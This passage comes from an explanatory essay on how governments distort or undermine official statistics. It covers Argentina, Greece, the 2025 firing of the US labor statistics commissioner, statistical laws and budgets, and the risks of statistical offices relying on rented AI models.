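Cavallo's check on Argentine inflation worked even though it borrowed the official spending weights, because the government had corrupted the inflation rate but not the weights. He did not even need the weights, since an unweighted index still showed inflation at twice the official rate. Outsiders can therefore detect a large falsehood with crude tools, provided they can first test those tools somewhere with honest statistics.

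Detecting a diffuse harm requires far more precision. Cavallo's index differed from official inflation by up to two percentage points a year in countries where he did not dispute the official figures. If Argentina's government had understated inflation by one point instead of twelve, he could not have distinguished the falsehood from the ordinary error of his method. To detect an extra tenth of a point of unemployment, an outside survey would need a proper random sample and up-to-date population totals to weight it, which in most countries come from the census.

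Outsiders also stop measuring when their money or interest runs out. Grants could not pay for the price project, so in 2011 its founders started a company, PriceStats, which sells its indices to central banks and financial firms. According to *Real Inflation Argentina* (2017), the project's public website replaced its original Argentine indices with a PriceStats index in August 2012, then dropped that index in February 2018 to concentrate on Venezuela. *The New York Times* announced in early 2021, during the pandemic, that it would stop tracking excess deaths because of staffing changes. The depression survey of 3,000 young adults would have needed about nine years of unchanged measurement to detect the harm, and none of these series lasted that long.

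## Legal and institutional protections, tested against the cases

A statistical series that runs for decades usually depends on government funding, and the government may dislike the results. Statistical laws and codes are meant to let governments fund the figures without controlling them.

### Four codes

| Code or law | Main requirement | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics (1994) | Offices choose their methods on professional grounds | The General Assembly endorsed them in 2014, but they are not binding |
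| European Statistics Code of Practice (2005, revised 2017) | The head of each office alone decides methods and releases | In use; EU law makes its core principles binding |
| US Evidence Act (2018) and "Trust Regulation" (2024) | Departments support their statistical agencies and let them judge the quality of their own work | In force, but a 2026 order from one department seems to conflict with them |
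| UK Statistics and Registration Service Act (2007) | A body independent of ministers oversees official statistics and reports to Parliament | In force; the regulator still grants and withdraws accreditation |

The four protections differ most in who can act when a government ignores them. Nobody enforces the UN principles. The European Commission can take a government to court for breaking EU statistical law. Britain's statistics regulator can withdraw a quality mark, as it did from police-recorded crime statistics, or criticise a minister in public, but it can't overrule ministers.

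In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote the Trust Regulation and oversees it, so enforcement depends on people who work for the president. The chief statistician, who coordinates the federal system from OMB, used to be a career official. *The Nation's Data at Risk* (Bowen, Citro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Trump administration gave the post to a political appointee who already had another full-time job. The report is part of a series on the health of federal statistics from the American Statistical Association (ASA), a professional body.

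Bowen and colleagues list ten things an agency should control, including its hiring, contracts and computer systems as well as its methods and publications. They call these "statistical integrity safeguards" because administrations of both parties have been sensitive about the words "autonomy" and "independence".

### Terms of office and dismissal

A fixed term lets the head of an office publish bad news without worrying about reappointment every year, but it offers little protection if the government can end the term at will.

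Erika McEntarfer became commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in January 2024. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*, 86 senators voted to confirm her. On 1 August 2025, BLS reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier counts for May and June by 258,000. President Trump dismissed her the same day, writing that the numbers were "RIGGED" to make him look bad. US law gives the commissioner a four-year term "unless sooner removed" and sets no grounds for removal, so the dismissal did not violate the statute, though it broke with custom.

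The administration has never produced evidence that BLS manipulated its data. Trump also accused McEntarfer of faking job figures to help Kamala Harris, citing a correction for an overstatement of 818,000 jobs. But BLS itself had announced that correction in August 2024, eleven weeks before the election.

The Senate could not stop the dismissal, but it influenced the choice of successor. Mutikani (2026) reports in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the bureau, and withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy commissioner, ran BLS in the meantime. On 7 August 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the bureau in 2015, by 51 votes to 47.

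BLS continued to publish bad news throughout that year, including job losses in some months. Hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, it announced the largest downward revisions since the ones before McEntarfer's dismissal. Matsumoto told senators that he would be the bureau's only political appointee, that career staff would approve any change in methods, and that BLS would publish the research supporting a change before making it.

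To falsify the figures, a new BLS commissioner would have to recruit or replace many of the staff who calculate them, as Argentina's government did at its statistical office. Figures unwelcome to the government are good evidence that this has not happened at BLS, although they can't rule out a small distortion.

A government can also get round a fixed term by leaving a post vacant. The director of the Census Bureau has a five-year term, and the president must give Congress reasons for ending it early. Robert Santos resigned from the post in February 2025, and that September a political appointee became acting director. *2026 Midyear Update*, the ASA's latest assessment (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026), reports that Trump had still not nominated a permanent director by July 2026. Permanent heads then ran only six of the 13 main statistical agencies. These cases suggest that the law should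 limit the grounds for dismissal and put a career deputy in charge whenever the post is empty.

### What the dismissal cost

*The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) uses McEntarfer's dismissal to estimate what trust in BLS is worth. Groshen is a former head of the bureau. The paper uses an index of economic policy uncertainty, based on how often American newspapers publish articles containing terms related to it. The index averaged 251.2 in the week before 1 August and 378.0 in the week that began that day, a rise of 50%.

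Bloom and colleagues attributed part of this rise to other news. BLS had announced large revisions that morning. They used jobs reports back to 1985 to estimate how much uncertainty such revisions usually cause, and adjusting for this left a rise of 118.4 points. That afternoon, Adriana Kugler resigned from the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. News articles naming McEntarfer outnumbered those naming Kugler by 400 to 168. If the dismissal and the resignation caused all of the remaining rise, in proportion to those article counts, the dismissal accounts for 83.4 points.

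Their preferred estimate is much lower, at 22.0 points. Of the 253 articles that week that mentioned uncertainty, 47 (18.6%) also mentioned McEntarfer or BLS, so they attributed that share of the 118.4 points to the dismissal.

To convert this into money, they used an earlier finding that a 90-point rise in the monthly index reduces industrial production by 1.1%. They applied that percentage to the whole economy and scaled it down to one week:

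loss = (22.0 / 90) × 1.1% × (12 / 52) × $31,098 billion ≈ $19.3 billion.

BLS had a budget of $704 million, so Bloom and colleagues put the benefit of trust at about $25 for every $1 of budget.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain. On the evening of 31 July, Trump signed an order setting new tariffs on dozens of countries, to take effect on 7 August. Bloom and colleagues had chosen a short period partly to avoid other swings in trade policy, but this news fell inside it. Their preferred estimate leaves out tariff articles that do not mention BLS, but it includes articles about the weak jobs report, which would have mentioned BLS even if Trump had not dismissed anyone.

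If the dismissal caused only 5% of the rise, the same formula would give a loss of $5.2 billion, or about $7 per $1 of budget. At the higher share of 70%, the loss would be about $104 per $1. The formula may also overstate the loss because factories probably react more strongly to uncertainty than the services that make up most of the economy. Bloom and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, since the public never lost all faith in BLS data and the data have many other uses.

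The ratio divides the estimated cost of one dismissal by the bureau's entire budget, so it does not measure the return on an extra dollar of funding.

Polls show a smaller change in public opinion than the newspaper index might suggest. Bowen and colleagues report that 57% of American adults tended to trust federal statistics in June 2025, 55% in August and 52% in September. If each poll surveyed about 1,000 people, the five-point fall from June to September would be near the limit of what sampling error could plausibly produce.

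### Control over methods

Sole authority over methods means that a minister who dislikes a figure cannot order the office to define or calculate it differently. A Greek court convicted Andreas Georgiou for using this authority, although the European code gave it to him.

The US Trust Regulation requires departments to give their statistical agencies "sufficient autonomy" to set their own quality standards. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce tested that rule with an order to two of its agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates GDP. The order restricts how they may stop readers from identifying individuals in published data. They may merge categories or withhold small numbers, but they may no longer add random noise to the figures. Pierson and colleagues think the order directly undermines the agencies' legal authority.

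People reasonably object to adding noise because it makes figures for small places less accurate. But merging categories can hide a harm that affects one group, just as the national death rate hid the rise in deaths among white Americans in midlife.

That summer the department also removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. Wang reports in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) that the change followed a bureau report linked to a think tank aligned with Trump. In October, 20 organisations, including the ASA and the American Association for Public Opinion Research, asked the department to restore the ban (COPAFS, *Request to Reconsider Specific Revisions to the Department of Commerce Scientific Integrity*, 2026).

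Removing the ban takes away a clear rule that an employee could cite when refusing an improper request, though interference is still illegal under the Evidence Act and the Trust Regulation. The administration has also proposed moving BLS from the Department of Labor to Commerce, which would put the bureau under the weaker policy.

### Release dates and early access

Statistical offices publish a calendar of future releases so that everyone can see when a figure is late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) released its July 2025 jobs report at 8:30 on the scheduled morning, and anyone who wanted to withhold it would have had to explain why. The calendar has remained in use since then. The BLS *Employment Situation News Release* (2026) for November, for example, came out on 4 December. Pierson and colleagues found that most of the agencies had largely kept to their schedules despite losing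 staff.

Analytical reports are easier to delay than monthly indicators. Bowen and colleagues cite a news report that the Department of Agriculture held back an analysis by its Economic Research Service because it forecast a larger trade deficit in farm goods. A release calendar also doesn't help if nobody collects the data, which is why there is no US unemployment rate for October 2025.

Limits on early access prevent politicians from preparing their response, or traders from profiting, before the public sees a figure. The US president's economic advisers receive the jobs figures the day before publication. In June 2018, about an hour before the figures came out, Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to them, and investors correctly took this as a sign of good news. British ministers used to see many figures up to 24 hours early, but the Office for National Statistics ended this for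 its own releases in 2017. Early access gives an official time to ask for changes to a figure, though it doesn't change the figure by itself.

### Budgets

A government can weaken an inconvenient statistical series by underfunding it, without altering any numbers. After inflation, the BLS budget for 2026 was 20.5% smaller than in 2009. Its staff fell by a fifth between 2024 and July 2026, from 2,321 to 1,846, and 12 of its 36 leadership posts were vacant. BLS has reduced the sample of prices used for its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. The senior Democrat on the House committee for education and the workforce asked for a hearing on such losses (Heckman, 2026, *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny*).

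Congress has prevented some of the cuts. The administration proposed reducing the BLS budget by 8% for 2026, but Congress raised it by 0.6% before inflation. In 2025, an extra $6 million prevented a planned 6% cut to the Current Population Survey's sample. That cut would have increased the survey's standard errors by about 3% (1/√0.94 ≈ 1.03). In the earlier example of a depression survey that needs nine years to detect a harm, a 6% sample cut would add about three months.

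Cancelling a series does much more damage than shrinking its sample. In 2025 the Department of Agriculture ended an annual survey of food insecurity that had begun in 1995. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data* argues that weaker statistics make it harder to detect harm from cuts to food aid and health coverage. The centre opposes those cuts, and its argument does not prove that anyone ended the survey to conceal their effects. But regardless of why it ended, if hunger rises slowly from 2026, researchers will no longer have the survey to compare new levels with those of the previous thirty years.

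Money that Congress approves is secure only if the government has to spend it. Congress gave the National Center for Education Statistics $122 million for its statistical work in 2025, but the Department of Education and OMB later agreed to spend $41 million of it. The centre's staff fell from about 100 to three in March 2025 and had recovered only to 12 by July 2026.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also directs BLS, the Census Bureau and BEA to use existing data to study how AI affects jobs, wages and the displacement of workers. The agencies would do this research with fewer staff, as each has lost about a fifth of its employees since 2024.

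### Openness and outside audit

Published methods and data let outsiders repeat a calculation and look for contradictions, as the University of Buenos Aires did with Argentina's wage and price figures. Openness also means publishing corrections. In early 2026 the US National Agricultural Statistics Service published a final estimate of the previous year's corn area that differed substantially from its earlier ones. Commentators blamed fewer replies from farmers, staff cuts, changes in planting or the weather. The service responded by planning to enlarge its June survey by about 35% and to compare its early forecasts with the final estimates every year.

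Such honesty is politically risky, since Trump used BLS's corrections as his pretext for dismissing McEntarfer. The administration also ended ten expert advisory committees in 2025, seven of which had served BLS, BEA and the Census Bureau. They had met in public and reviewed the agencies' plans. In May 2026, BLS held open forums with outside researchers about data missing because of the government shutdown, but the forums have no permanent standing.

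An outside auditor is more useful if it can demand records. Eurostat gained that power only after the Greek crisis began, when a 2010 law let its staff examine the accounts of the public bodies included in a country's deficit figure. Since 2011 the EU has also been able to fine a euro-area country up to 0.2% of its GDP for misreporting its deficit or debt deliberately or through serious negligence. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had failed to report health spending, and Austria about €27 million in 2018 over misreported accounts in Salzburg.

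These cases show that an auditor with legal powers can find and punish misreporting, even by a regional government. But the fines cover only deficits and debt, not unemployment or mental health. An auditor who checks whether a figure follows the agreed definition may also miss a harm that the definition leaves out.

### Compulsory answers and safe staff

A legal duty to answer kept response to Canada's long census form high, but AI could make such a duty less effective. Johnson and Williams point out in *AI Threats to Official Statistics* that people could comply by having an AI tool invent their answers. Dishonest interviewers could use the same tools to fabricate interviews. A compulsory survey would then still have a high response rate, but the replies might be false.

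Legal protection for staff matters because they are often the first to know that a figure is false. In June 2026 a White House order made about 8,000 federal employees easier to dismiss. Pierson and colleagues found that these employees include some statisticians at OMB and the chief of staff of the Economic Research Service, though the order names no other statistical agency. Mutikani gives an estimate of 50,000 for the number of employees the administration eventually intends to reclassify. The new category is for people who influence policy, and Groshen objects that producing statistics is not a policy-influencing job, even though the statistics affect policy.

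The Department of Commerce also removed explicit safeguards for whistleblowers from its integrity policy when it removed the ban on interference. The Department of Agriculture suspended a dozen employees of the Economic Research Service while it investigated how *The Wall Street Journal* had learned that the food insecurity survey was ending. Bowen and colleagues ask why the end of a public survey should be a secret.

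### The protections against the cases

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the history of each case. "Present" means the protection largely held, and "absent" means it was missing or too weak to matter. "Broken" means the government overrode or weakened it. "No help" means it would not have prevented what happened.

| Protection | Soviet Union 1937 | China 1958–61 | Argentina 2007–15 | Greece before 2010 | Canada 2011 | United States 2025–26 |
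|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on dismissing the head | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | No help | Absent |
| Sole authority over methods | No help | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Broken |
| Fixed release dates | Absent | Absent | No help | No help | No help | Present |
| Limits on early access | No help | No help | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Secure budget | No help | No help | No help | No help | No help | Absent |
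| Published methods and data | Absent | Absent | Broken | Absent | Present | Present |
| Outside audit | Absent | Absent | Broken | Absent | No help | Present |
| Compulsory response | No help | No help | No help | No help | Broken | Absent |
| Legal safety for staff | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | No help | Broken |

Published data and outside audits were missing or broken in all four cases in which a government hid or falsified figures. Where data stayed public, people could see the damage. Statistics Canada published its response rates and withheld unreliable results, and outsiders can list most of what American agencies have lost. Fixed release dates, by contrast, would not have stopped Argentina from publishing false inflation figures.

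Better laws alone would probably not have protected the Soviet or Chinese figures, because no court would have enforced those laws against Stalin or Mao. Greece had a milder version of this problem after 2010. The law had made its statistical office independent, but prosecutors and judges still punished the head of the office for acting independently.

Something went wrong in all six cases. They can't show how often a protection stopped a minister from interfering, since successful deterrence leaves little trace.

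### Does legal independence improve accuracy?

There is little direct evidence across countries on whether statistical laws make official figures more honest. The closest is Martinez's finding, based on night-time light, that autocracies exaggerate their economic growth compared with democracies. But democracies also have freer newspapers, stronger courts and opposition parties, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a statistical law. Governments that intend to report honestly may also be more willing to pass such a law, so honest figures in countries that have one wouldn't show that the law caused the honesty.

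Research on central banks suggests that laws alone may not secure an institution's independence. In the early 1990s, the economist Alex Cukierman and colleagues found that in rich countries, central banks with more legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence was a poor predictor of inflation, and how often governments replaced the governor was a better one. The same may be true of statistical offices. The US commissioner's four-year term, for example, was set in law but offered little protection.

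Researchers could study the question more directly by measuring the gap between official growth and growth estimated from night-time light, before and after countries strengthened their statistical laws. They would then compare any change in that gap with the change in countries that kept their laws the same. Few countries have made such reforms, and light is an imprecise measure of growth, so even this comparison might be inconclusive.

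### What the codes leave open about AI

None of the four codes was designed for an office that rents an essential tool from an AI company. They protect the office from ministers, but a supplier with no political motive can also change a figure by updating its model. Statistics Canada had a similar problem with its computer systems. A separate government department controlled them and could in effect veto the agency's decisions, so the agency's head, Wayne Smith, resigned in 2016.

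Some researchers have proposed ways to reduce this dependence. The economist John Haltiwanger told Economic Innovation Group that statistical agencies should collect and process private-sector data themselves, because only they have the lists of households and businesses needed to make results representative. They could obtain records directly from payroll companies, with employers' consent. He also wants agencies to run old and new systems side by side during a transition, and to make any use of AI transparent. Johnson and Williams recommend regularly testing agencies' defences against hackers, and analysing data where they are stored instead of gathering them into one large target.

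These proposals do not settle who should control the model, what happens to the original answers or who should pay for checks. The suggestions that follow are inferences from the earlier cases.

An office that rents a model should have a contractual right to keep using the same version, and enough notice before a change to run the old and new versions side by side. Alternatively, it could use an open-weight model, which it can download and run on its own computers, so that the supplier could not withdraw or alter its copy. Such a model may be less accurate than the best commercial one, but its errors would not change because of the supplier's updates.

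Keeping the original answers would let an office repair a break in a series. Suppose an old model classifies 10% of one year's answers as describing depression, and a new model classifies 12% of the next year's. The rise could come from people's answers or from the change of model. If the office runs the new model on the first year's answers and gets 11.7%, then 1.7 points of the rise came from the change of model and only 0.3 from people's answers. An office that had kept only the codes assigned by the old model could not make this comparison.

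Privacy is the main objection, because people describe illnesses and family troubles in their own words. Johnson and Williams warn that AI makes it easier to break into computer systems and to identify people by combining data. An office could reduce the risk by storing the answers without names on its own machines and forbidding the supplier to keep copies or use the answers to train models. The office would still have to decide how long it is justified in keeping such sensitive material for the chance of recovering a baseline.

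A reference sample that checks only classification would be cheap. If two people each spent three minutes on each of 3,000 answers, the work would take 300 hours. At an assumed $60 an hour, that is $18,000 a year, a tiny part of the BLS budget. Checking whether the answers are genuine would cost far more. At an assumed $500 each, 3,000 interviews in people's homes would cost $1.5 million.

The supplier should not pay for either check, for the same reason that the lead industry should not have paid for nearly all research on lead. Money from a parent department is safer, but the department can still withdraw it. The Social Security Administration sets the budget of its own statistical office, and in 2025 it eliminated that office's main research programme. Pierson and colleagues report that USAFacts, a group that promotes access to government data, has proposed that Congress, rather than the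 tax agency, set the budget for tax statistics. The same arrangement would suit a reference sample. If the statistical office also put the results on its release calendar each year, the public would notice a missing figure if anyone cancelled the check.
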